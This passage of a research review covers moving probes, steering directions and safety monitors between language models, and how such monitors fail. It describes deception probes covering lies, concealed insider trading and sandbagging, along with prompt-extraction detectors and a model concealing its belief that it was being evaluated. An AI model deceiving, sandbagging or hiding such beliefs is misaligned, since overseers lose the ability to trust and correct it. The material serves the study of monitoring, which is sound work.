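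However, distillation does not seem to explain all the similarity inside models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for directions that separate true from false statements in 14 small models, one direction for each category of fact. The directions for different categories were arranged similarly in every pair of models. Vicidomini had predicted that shared distillation lineage would explain this, but two models trained from scratch without a teacher fitted the common arrangement better than either of the distilled families. This is useful evidence because the prediction could have succeeded, but it comes from a few small models, and models without a teacher can still share much of their training text.

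*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models at the current scale cannot have completely independent training data, and it leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world. Comparing language models with image models reduces the overlap in training data, because one kind learns from text and the other from pictures. Agreement is also weakest in these comparisons, at about 0.3 rather than 0.5. Some of the difference may come from the lack of shared data, but some must come from the inputs, since a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows.

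Zhou, Salhan and colleagues trained small models on separate languages, so their models are closer to a typologist's sample of unrelated languages. The similarity that let a rotation carry information between these models is very unlikely to come from copying, although the models had the same task and their training texts describe the same world. No comparable experiment exists for features such as harmfulness or deception. Until one does, researchers who find such a feature in ten models should check how many were fine-tuned or distilled from the same source, and count those as closer to one case than to several.

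## Moving truth and sentiment probes between three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and tested them both as probes and for steering. The directions kept most of their accuracy as probes in a new model, but usually kept less of their steering effect.

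### Fitting a map on neutral text

The researchers gave all three models the same sentences from Wikipedia and saved each model's activation at the last token, a little less than halfway through its layers. For each ordered pair of models, A and B, they fitted a matrix M and a constant vector b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M. They used 12,800 texts, made from 6,400 sentences that each appeared once in full and once cut in half. They also fitted a map in the other direction:

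h_A ≈ N h_B + c.

They fitted M and N separately, so N is not the inverse of M. If the models have different widths, neither matrix has an exact inverse.

None of these sentences is labelled for truth or sentiment. If researchers fitted the map on labelled statements, it could learn to match A's activations for true statements to B's, and the transferred probe would then work partly because the map had learned the property being probed. A map fitted on neutral text can transfer a truth probe only if the correspondence between the two models on ordinary sentences also holds for the directions in which they encode truth.

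The maps explained only 48 to 70% of the variance in the other model's activations on new neutral sentences, and only 13 to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment.

### One rule for probes and another for steering

A steering direction is a change in the activation. If someone adds d to an activation h in model A, the corresponding activation in B moves from Mh + b to M(h + d) + b. The difference is Md, so a steering direction moves forward through the map:

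d becomes Md.

A probe with weights w gives A's activation the score w·h_A. To compute that score in B, researchers first have to estimate A's activation from B's, which requires the reverse map:

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC. A probe therefore moves by the transpose of the reverse map:

w becomes Nᵀw.

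These rules can give very different results for the same vector. Suppose the map from B to A is N = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the map from A to B is its inverse, M = diag(0.5, 2). The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B as a probe and (0.5, 2) as a steering direction. The cosine between these two vectors is 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47.

The carried probe, (2, 0.5), and the carried steering vector, (0.5, 2), are each correct for their purpose. An activation of (3, 4) in A has a probe score of 3 + 4 = 7 and corresponds to (1.5, 8) in B. The carried probe gives the same score there, 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, but using (0.5, 2) as a probe would give 16.75. Steering A by (1, 1) moves the activation to (4, 5), which corresponds to (2, 10) in B, a shift of (0.5, 2) from (1.5, 8). This steering raises the probe score by 2 in both models. Murphy and Brostow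 (2026) make the same point in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* about changes of coordinates within one model, which change both the steering and readout vectors but not the effect of steering on the readout.

The rules differ only if the map stretches some directions more than others. For a pure rotation, the inverse is the transpose, so both rules give the same vector.

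### From the best probe to the mean difference

Even within one model, the best probe may not be the best steering direction. The usual steering direction is the difference between the mean activations on texts with a property and on texts without it. The Fisher discriminant, a standard formula for a probe, adjusts this difference for how much the activations vary within each group.

Suppose the group averages differ by (2, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Using this difference as the probe puts the groups' average scores 5 apart, but the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 4.03. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUROC is 0.81. The discriminant divides each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The average scores are again 5 apart, but the standard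 deviation within a group falls to 2.24 and the AUROC rises to 0.94.

Sadeghi and Becker's full set of directions runs from one kind of vector to the other. If Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes the variation within the groups, each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

In the example, this formula divides each coordinate by its variance plus λ. With λ = 0 the result is the discriminant, with λ = 1 it is (0.4, 0.8), and with a very large λ it points almost exactly along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per coordinate, so that its values are comparable between models.

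For truthfulness, they used 5,882 answers labelled true or false from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. The steering effect for truthfulness is how much the push raises the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is how much the push raises the likelihood of words like "great" relative to words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

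A harder push has a larger effect but also disturbs the model's other behavior. The researchers measured this side effect as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They tried six strengths for each direction and estimated its effect at the strength where the side effect reached a fixed level. This keeps a direction from appearing more effective simply because it disrupts the model more, although directions that disrupt neutral sentences equally may still disrupt the task by different amounts.

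In all six combinations of model and property, the best probe was nearer the discriminant and the best steering direction was nearer the mean difference. Probe AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 close to λ = τ and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at λ = 10τ or higher. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, though a direction in between steered better than either. That advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

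The best direction for detecting truthfulness can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose one coordinate contains truthfulness plus topic, and another contains only topic. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the topic and leaves only truthfulness. But steering with that probe also changes the second coordinate, which pushes the model towards a different topic.

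### How much survived the move

For each ordered pair of models, Sadeghi and Becker moved a probe and a mean difference from A to B by the appropriate rule and compared them with B's own. Since a useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5, they counted only the part above 0.5. The percentages are the share of B's own performance that the carried direction kept:

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
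|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe kept more than the steering direction in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

Retention figures make the loss look smaller than it is. If B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the carried probe keeps 85% of the part above chance, the carried probe's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.84, so it ranks 16% of pairs wrongly instead of 10%. Qwen's own truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.96. The probe carried over from Llama kept 81% of the part above chance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.87, so it ranked about 13% of pairs wrongly, compared with 4% for Qwen's own probe.

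Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma was a clear case of a shared probe without shared steering. For sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, both the probe and steering were strongly shared. The other nine comparisons were inconclusive because steering kept between 53% and 72%. The thresholds are round numbers, so these results don't rule out the pattern, but they are a good reason to treat it as a tendency rather than a finding about each pair.

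The evidence for this tendency is also weaker than 12 comparisons would suggest, because they involve only three models, each of which appears in two-thirds of them. The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a very good probe can lose much of its separation (the distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations) before its AUROC falls far. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation instead, the carried probes kept 65 to 79% of it, and steering kept less than the probes did in nine comparisons, down from eleven. The nine included all six truthfulness comparisons.

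The choice of steering direction also matters. With the direction at λ = 10τ, transferred truthfulness steering kept close to 100% of the effect of B's own direction at the same λ in three of the six pairs, and 40 to 50% in the others. Steering transfer may therefore be weak partly because it used the mean difference as the direction. The maps may also contribute, since they fitted the truthfulness texts worst.

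The gap between probing and steering was clearest for a third property, whether a model can answer a trivia question correctly. Probes moved between models kept 89 to 96% of their performance, while steering towards "I don't know" kept 30 to 79% of its effect on questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent. The researchers had made no prediction about this comparison, but one advantage is that the models' own probes were further from the maximum AUROC than for the other two properties.

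They also swapped the rules on purpose, moving probes by the steering rule and mean differences by the probe rule. Probes moved by the steering rule did almost no better than chance in Gemma, and in one case slightly worse, but kept 62 to 87% of their performance in the other two models. Gemma's mean differences kept 62 to 81% of their steering effect in Llama and Qwen under the steering rule, but almost none under the probe rule. A developer who used the wrong rule might easily conclude that two models have nothing in common.

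A rotation fitted on the same neutral text moved probes about as well as the more flexible maps in 10 of the 12 comparisons. It did worse for sentiment probes moved into Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the more flexible maps. The models' spaces therefore differ by more than a rotation, but for many probes the extra flexibility makes little difference.

### Stitching models of the same family

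Chen, Merullo and colleagues had already used the same two rules on more closely related models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They paired a small model with a larger one from each of three families: Pythia-70m with 160m, GPT-2 small with medium, and Gemma-2 2B with 9B. Each pair shared a tokenizer and the same kind of training data.

In model stitching, researchers run the first layers of one model, convert the activations with a fitted map, and run the later layers of another model on the result. Chen and colleagues trained the maps in both directions together on web text, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it. When GPT-2 medium continued from GPT-2 small's activations, its prediction error was 3.08, nearly the same as the small model's 3.07 and worse than its usual 2.77. The larger model could use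 the small model's activations but couldn't recover the information missing from them.

The maps can move a whole SAE. A latent's encoder weights work like a probe and its decoder direction works like a steering vector, so moving a latent requires both rules. For an SAE with encoder E and decoder D, the new encoder in B is EN and the new decoder is MD, with matching changes to the constants.

Without further training, these SAEs worked poorly in the larger models. GPT-2 small's SAE left 11% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 39% in GPT-2 medium. For the Gemma pair, the figures were 21% and 42%. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions. For example, an SAE from Pythia-70m can describe only a 512-dimensional part of Pythia-160m's 768-dimensional space.

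The transferred SAEs were still useful as a starting point. Training an SAE for Pythia-160m to about 90% explained variance took about 30 to 50% less computation when it started from the transferred SAE instead of random weights. This comparison includes the computation for the maps, which was about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not for the small model's SAE. The method therefore saves computation only for developers who already have that SAE or want one anyway. For small dictionaries, the maps took more computation than they saved.

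### Which features moved well

Chen and colleagues also asked which latents survived the move between models. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example from "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" to "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a latent as structural if it fired on every version, like one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it didn't, like one for food. To compare a latent before and after the move, they multiplied its activation by its direct effect on the next word's score and correlated the results over many tokens.

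Structural latents transferred fairly well as a group, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. This is consistent with the close matches between latents for single tokens in Pythia and Mamba. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a map from a smaller model could not supply. But their sorting method is rough, since it counted any latent that missed even one version of a sentence as semantic.

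A few latents with a known role in GPT-2 small largely kept that role in GPT-2 medium. Two of them resemble known "entropy" units, which affect a model's confidence more than its choice of word, and they had the same characteristic properties in the larger model. Another latent reduced the activity of an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) in each model. Unexpectedly, it also increased the activity of a different head in GPT-2 medium, so its role was not entirely the same.

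Without refitting, probes built on a few latents did better than probes on random latents on most of eight classification tasks. They did badly at identifying programming languages and human languages, but refitting them on the same transferred latents fixed this. The latents evidently still contained the information, and only the probe weights needed to change.

Steering was even less consistent. In the Gemma pair, the researchers steered each model to answer English prompts in another language. These are the shares of Gemma-2 9B's answers that came out in the intended language:

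| Language | Direction from the 9B model itself | Direction carried from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Bulgarian | 24% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Directions for languages that are common on the web tended to carry over better. The French result shows why retention figures in general need caution, since they are only meaningful if the model's own direction is a good standard. The French one evidently was not, because the carried direction had more than seven times its effect.

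Directions for following format instructions in chat moved less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the directions at tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which rarely occur in the web text used to fit the maps. Sadeghi and Becker's maps also fitted the texts of interest less well than neutral text, so a map's average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will move a particular direction.

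Chen and colleagues tested probes on the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs and language steering on the Gemma pair, so their results can't show whether probing or steering transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker could compare the two because they tested both on transfer between the same models. Those models also came from different families.

### Reading a property and using it

A probe can work in two models that use the property it detects differently. Suppose that in both model A and model B, the first coordinate of the activation encodes whether a statement is true. A's later layers use this coordinate to compute an answer, while B's later layers use only the second coordinate. A truth probe would work perfectly in both models and transfer perfectly between them, but shifting the activation along the first coordinate would change only A's answers.

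A direction can steer a model even when it is a poor probe. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe, yet adding it made true answers more likely. Carried directions can also have a similar effect without being similar vectors. The sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen had 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference, although their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02.

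Even when one model successfully uses another's activations, the two may represent different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched models trained for different tasks, and even clusters of random noise, into image classifiers. Researchers often train the stitching map on the task itself, and such a map may need little more than distinct clusters that it can match to the right answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a new test because models that rely on different cues can still appear compatible. Sadeghi and Becker's maps are less open to this objection because they were trained without the labels.

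Other evidence on whether models use directions in similar ways is mixed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained to convert one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models with a GPT-like design, it identified the matching activation 45 to 50% of the time, well above chance. But whether inserting the converted activations changed the second model's output depended on the architectures. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a study by Agarwal of steering between five models found that directions taken from another model succeeded in 71.0% of cases, and the models' own directions in 68.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, and a baseline reached 65.7%, so the test was a poor way to tell good directions from bad ones.

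Murphy and Brostow provide the best evidence that separately trained models respond alike. For each of thousands of words, they calculated the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other, repeating this for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. They also checked the side effects, since a push towards "dog" should favour "puppy" more than "carburetor". The effects of the carried direction and of the receiving model's own direction on 2,499 other words had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high.

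These directions are a favourable case for transfer, because Murphy and Brostow defined them by their effect on the output and fitted the rotation on other directions of the same kind. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness, which no single word stands for, and fitted their maps on activations, so the two results don't conflict. But steering directions evidently don't always transfer poorly, and how well they transfer may depend on the property and on what researchers use to fit the map.

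## Moving deception and harmfulness detectors between models

People can deceive by saying something false, leaving something out, or pretending to be worse at a task than they are. Researchers label all of these "deception", but a language model may represent them differently. A deception probe can therefore fail even on the model it was trained on.

### Is deception one category within a model?

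Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using simple role-playing scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie. They then tested it on three other kinds of deception in the same model:

- Denying insider trading that the model had already concealed: AUROC 0.874
- Reporting on its trading and leaving out the inside information: 0.706
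- Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on some tasks, here on instruction: 0.606

To find out whether the information was missing, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Probes trained on each kind of deception within these 100 dimensions scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading tasks and 0.869 on sandbagging. Llama's activations evidently differ between honest and deceptive replies in every setting, but the direction learned from role-playing generalises badly.

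Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples of each target behaviour to select the probe's components, while still fitting its weights on role-playing. With only 8 to 15 components on average, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for the trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. No component was selected for all three behaviours, and the two insider-trading tasks had none in common. This suggests that deception is not a single category in Llama, but the evidence is not conclusive. The search added one component at a time and stopped when the gains became small, so it could have missed others that would also have helped.

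The components also give some idea of what the original probe had learned. GPT-5-mini used the role-playing texts at each component's two extremes to describe it and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The original probe relied heavily on one component that contrasted an explicit "No" with an admission, which was rated 3. Another, which contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, was rated 6, the highest any component received. The search had selected it for two of the three behaviours. A probe restricted to the 19 components that twice received a 6 scored 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which makes sense because a model that underperforms on a test has nothing to deny.

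The study covers one layer of one model, and its training set had only 59 honest replies. Still, it shows that a "deception probe" may detect only the kind of deception in its training data.

### A deception probe in three model families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on one model also works on models from other families. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each answered factual questions honestly when asked plainly, and falsely when told to play a fiction game that treated the correct answer as wrong.

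Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, through all three models and described every other activation by its cosine with each anchor's activation, without fitting a transfer map between the models. This relative code has 48 numbers however wide the model is. In a two-dimensional example, an activation of (3, 4) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In another model whose space is the same but rotated by a quarter-turn, the activation becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8.

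Real models are not rotated copies of each other, and cosines may be higher or more variable in one model than in another. Nyoma therefore rescaled each of the 48 numbers within each model by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the cosines with one anchor have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in one model, and an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in another. A cosine of 0.35 in the first model and one of 0.77 in the second both become 1.

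The transferred probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98 across the six ordered pairs of the three models, with an average of 0.933. The AUROC for the transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, for example, was 0.96.

However, the lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting long prompts. To test this, Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Between Qwen and SmolLM2, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer between Phi-3 and the other models collapsed or reversed. For example, the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

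An AUROC near 0 means the probe still separated the two groups but ranked them in reverse. Nyoma reports that the filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's codes, calls the length control "mixed" and treats Phi-3 as unresolved. This description is fair, but it means the result has passed the control for only one pair of families.

### What else could the probe detect?

Even when the prompts are equally long, they differ in more than honesty, because one asks a plain question and the other sets up a fiction and tells the model to say something false. The probe might detect the fiction or the instruction instead of dishonesty, and some signs suggest that it does. In a related test within Qwen, probes trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. Early layers have done little processing, so the wording of the prompt may have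 been enough to identify the lies.

Nyoma also trained probes on either the fiction game or a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and tested them on the other. When both the game and the model family changed, the average AUROC was 0.821, so the probes evidently do not depend entirely on the wording of one template. But both games include an instruction to mislead someone, and the probes could still be detecting that instruction.

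Nyoma also tested steering by adding the difference between the average lying and honest activations to Qwen while it answered eight questions honestly. All eight answers became false by a loose criterion, but they were incoherent text in the style of a story, and none was a plausible lie. Subtracting the direction from lying activations never restored truthful answers. Nyoma concludes that deception can be read from activations but cannot be controlled in this way. Another explanation is that the direction mostly represents the fictional setting.

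The best control would be a prompt with the same kind of game in which the model tells the truth. Nyoma used one for a different measure, how widely a text's activations spread across directions. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3, the spread was greater for every lie the model invented in the bluffing game than for its truthful answer to the same question when it was told to help a teammate. Adding this control would make the cross-family probe result much more convincing. Even then, the results of Yoo and Skapars suggest that a probe for role-played lies could transfer well between models and still miss other kinds of deception in all of them.

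### Safety probes on new model families

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested relative codes on more models and on a task closer to real monitoring. Each model replied to prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections, and a separate classifier labelled the replies safe or unsafe. The probes had to predict these labels from the activations of the model that wrote the reply.

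Their anchors were the 600 training prompts from the same collection. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector, so they did not have to match layers between models, and measured the angle between that vector and each anchor's vector. For a new model, they chose the probe that had transferred best among the models they already had labels for.

Probes trained and tested on the same model had average AUROCs of 0.949 on BeaverTails and 0.875 on Toxic-chat. The transferred probes scored as follows:

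| Model receiving the probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the six original models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Five of the original six models, three Qwen and two Llama, had a relative among the possible sources. The three new models, Gemma, GPT-OSS and OLMo, come from other families. Transfer to Gemma and GPT-OSS was much worse, but transfer to OLMo worked well even though it is also unrelated to the original six. The BeaverTails figures for the new families are very uncertain because only 1.0 to 4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 replies in a test set of 200 prompts.

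Probes for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question transferred much better, with AUROCs of 0.902 to 0.944 on the same three new models. This is probably in part because the correct answer is the same for every model, while the safety of a reply depends on what each model writes. Spike asked whether success on known cases predicts success on the next one for linguistic categories. For models, the answer seems to depend on the property being probed. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem barely beat chance on GPT-OSS, at 0.524. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present, as with deception in Llama, but the rule learned from other models did not fit.

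### Carrying safety directions to other models

Developers may also want to transfer a direction that makes a model safer. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) took such directions from language models and used them to steer image generators. To find each direction, they used 1,000 pairs of prompts from an existing dataset. The prompts in each pair described nearly the same scene, but one was safe and the other unsafe. They averaged the differences between a language model's activations on the two prompts across all pairs.

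An image generator uses a network called a text encoder to turn the prompt into activations that guide the picture. Poppi and colleagues fitted a map from the language model to this encoder on about 27,000 harmless texts, then moved the safety direction forward through it, following the rule for steering directions. The map can stretch or shrink a direction arbitrarily, so they reset its length using the harmless texts. If activations are typically five times as long in the encoder as in the language model, a safety direction of length 2 is rescaled to length 10.

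They used two automatic detectors to count unsafe images. The table gives the percentage of prompts from a standard test set that produced an unsafe image, with directions from Llama-3.1-8B in the last two columns:

| Image generator | No steering | Random direction | Generator's own direction | From Llama, rotation | From Llama, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7 | 28.1 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
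| Flux1-Dev | 28.6 | 29.9 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4 | 22.2 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 17.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 10.5 |

The rotation appears to work best, but it often damaged the images. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised a standard measure of distance from reference images from 31.7 to 73.5. The linear map is more informative because it reduced unsafe images nearly as much as the generator's own direction did, with about the same change in image quality. The random direction, which serves as a control, had little effect on the two Flux models, so the transferred direction must carry something specific to safety there. On the other two generators, some of the improvement could come from any disturbance to the encoder.

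These encoders are language models or close to them, so the directions only had to transfer between text models. Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo use Qwen models as encoders, while in the Flux models the direction was applied to a T5 encoder. With the linear map, a direction from Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better than Llama's on the Qwen-based generators (15.1% and 10.1% unsafe images) and worse on the Flux models (15.0% and 16.1%). Coming from the same model family may have helped the transfer but was not necessary for it.

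Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, moved safety vectors between two models without any map. Their method, ROSI, takes the mean difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and changes the model's weights so that they always push activations in this direction. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so they could give each model the other's vector.

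On a set of adversarial harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on the 14B model fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with its own vector and to 34.5% with the 32B model's vector. The success rate of attacks on the 32B model fell from 83.3% to 72.6% with its own vector and to 76.9% with the 14B model's.

This is surprising, because the coordinates of separately trained models should not correspond. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which also have equal widths, and the probes performed at chance. The two Qwen models might have similar coordinates because of how their developer trained them. Or many vectors of this size might make a model refuse more often. Abu Shairah and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

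### A detector based on output probabilities

A detector can avoid the problem of coordinates by using a quantity that every language model computes. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used output probabilities to detect requests meant to make a model reveal hidden text, such as its developer's instructions. Their detector, LeakGauge, adds the fixed sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" after the user's request. It then records the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a small network turns these probabilities into a risk score. When the researchers replaced the sentence with an unrelated one about planning a weekend trip, the AUROC fell by 0.178 on average, so the meaning of the sentence matters.

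Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 11 models, and the AUROC was at least 0.944 even when both the attacks and the hidden text were new. They then applied networks trained on one model to others without retraining them. Different models split the sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the researchers cut or padded the list of probabilities to the right length.

Detectors moved between sizes of the same model generation, such as Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.97. Those moved between other models had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.96. On one Qwen3 model, the AUROC was 0.952 with the model's own network but never more than 0.64 with another model's. The probabilities are defined the same way in every model, but a value that is unusually high for one model may be ordinary for another.

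Some of the weakest scores may also come from detectors that ranked the texts backwards. None of the reported AUROCs is below 0.5, although a detector that fails to transfer should sometimes fall slightly below chance. In a separate control, Zhang and colleagues reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. If they did the same here, a detector that ranked the texts backwards would look as good as one that ranked them correctly.

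In these studies, detectors seem to transfer more dependably between related models, but relatedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The good results between unrelated models make a transferred detector worth testing, but they don't justify relying on one without testing it.

### From a good ranking to a working monitor

As Shire and Kim found with updated models, a fixed threshold can fail even when the AUROC hardly changes. Suppose harmless messages have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages. If the developer moves the monitor to another model and every score shifts by the same amount, the results change as follows:

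| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| −1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones. The original monitor catches 750 of these and raises about 10,000 false alarms. After the upward shift, it catches about 950 but raises about 92,000 false alarms. After the downward shift, it misses most of the harmful messages, but it seems to work better because it raises hardly any false alarms.

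Rescaling the scores within each model, as Nyoma did with the relative codes, does not solve this. Suppose honest texts score 0 on average and lies score 2. In a test with equal numbers of both, the overall average is 1, so a rescaled score of 0 falls midway between the groups. In ordinary use, if only 1% of texts are lies, the overall average is 0.02, and a threshold at a rescaled score of 0 would flag about half of the honest texts.

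Even with a new threshold, two detectors with nearly the same AUROC may not be equally useful, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Zhang and colleagues compared LeakGauge with classifiers that use only the user's text. PromptGuard-2 had an AUROC of 0.927 after further training, and PIGuard had 0.921 as released. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, PromptGuard-2 detected 85% of attacks and PIGuard detected 67%. Bakker and Louizos likewise found that transferring their probes reduced the share of cases detected at a 10% false-alarm rate more than it reduced AUROC.

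Developers can correct the false-alarm rate without any harmful examples. If nearly all ordinary messages are harmless, they can run 10,000 of them through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1% exceed. But this doesn't measure how many harmful messages the monitor still catches, which requires many labelled harmful examples from the new model. If the monitor catches 75 of 100 examples, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 66% to 84%.

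Once developers have labelled examples, they can also use them to train a new probe. In Yoo and Skapars's study, the task about denying insider trading had only 122 clearly labelled replies, yet a probe trained on them reached at least 0.936, compared with 0.874 for the role-playing probe. A transferred probe is therefore most useful when developers have too few labelled examples from a new model to train a probe, or are still collecting them.

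### Text descriptions as a common medium

Another possibility is to translate activations into ordinary language, so that people or a language model can apply one definition of deception to descriptions from every model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed a method for this translation. It trains two modules that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation.

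The description serves the same purpose as the list of active latents in a sparse autoencoder, but anyone can read it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. This matters because training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable. A description only has to help the second module rebuild the activation, so the two modules could in principle come to use some words in unusual ways.

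Comparing models is harder because each model has its own pair of modules. The same phrase might mean different things in descriptions from different pairs, much as "subject" can be defined by different tests in two grammars. If descriptions of two models both mention an intention to mislead, researchers still have to check, for each model, how often such descriptions are right. They also have to measure the false-alarm rate for each model, as they would for a probe.

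Reading activations has become more urgent for Anthropic. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
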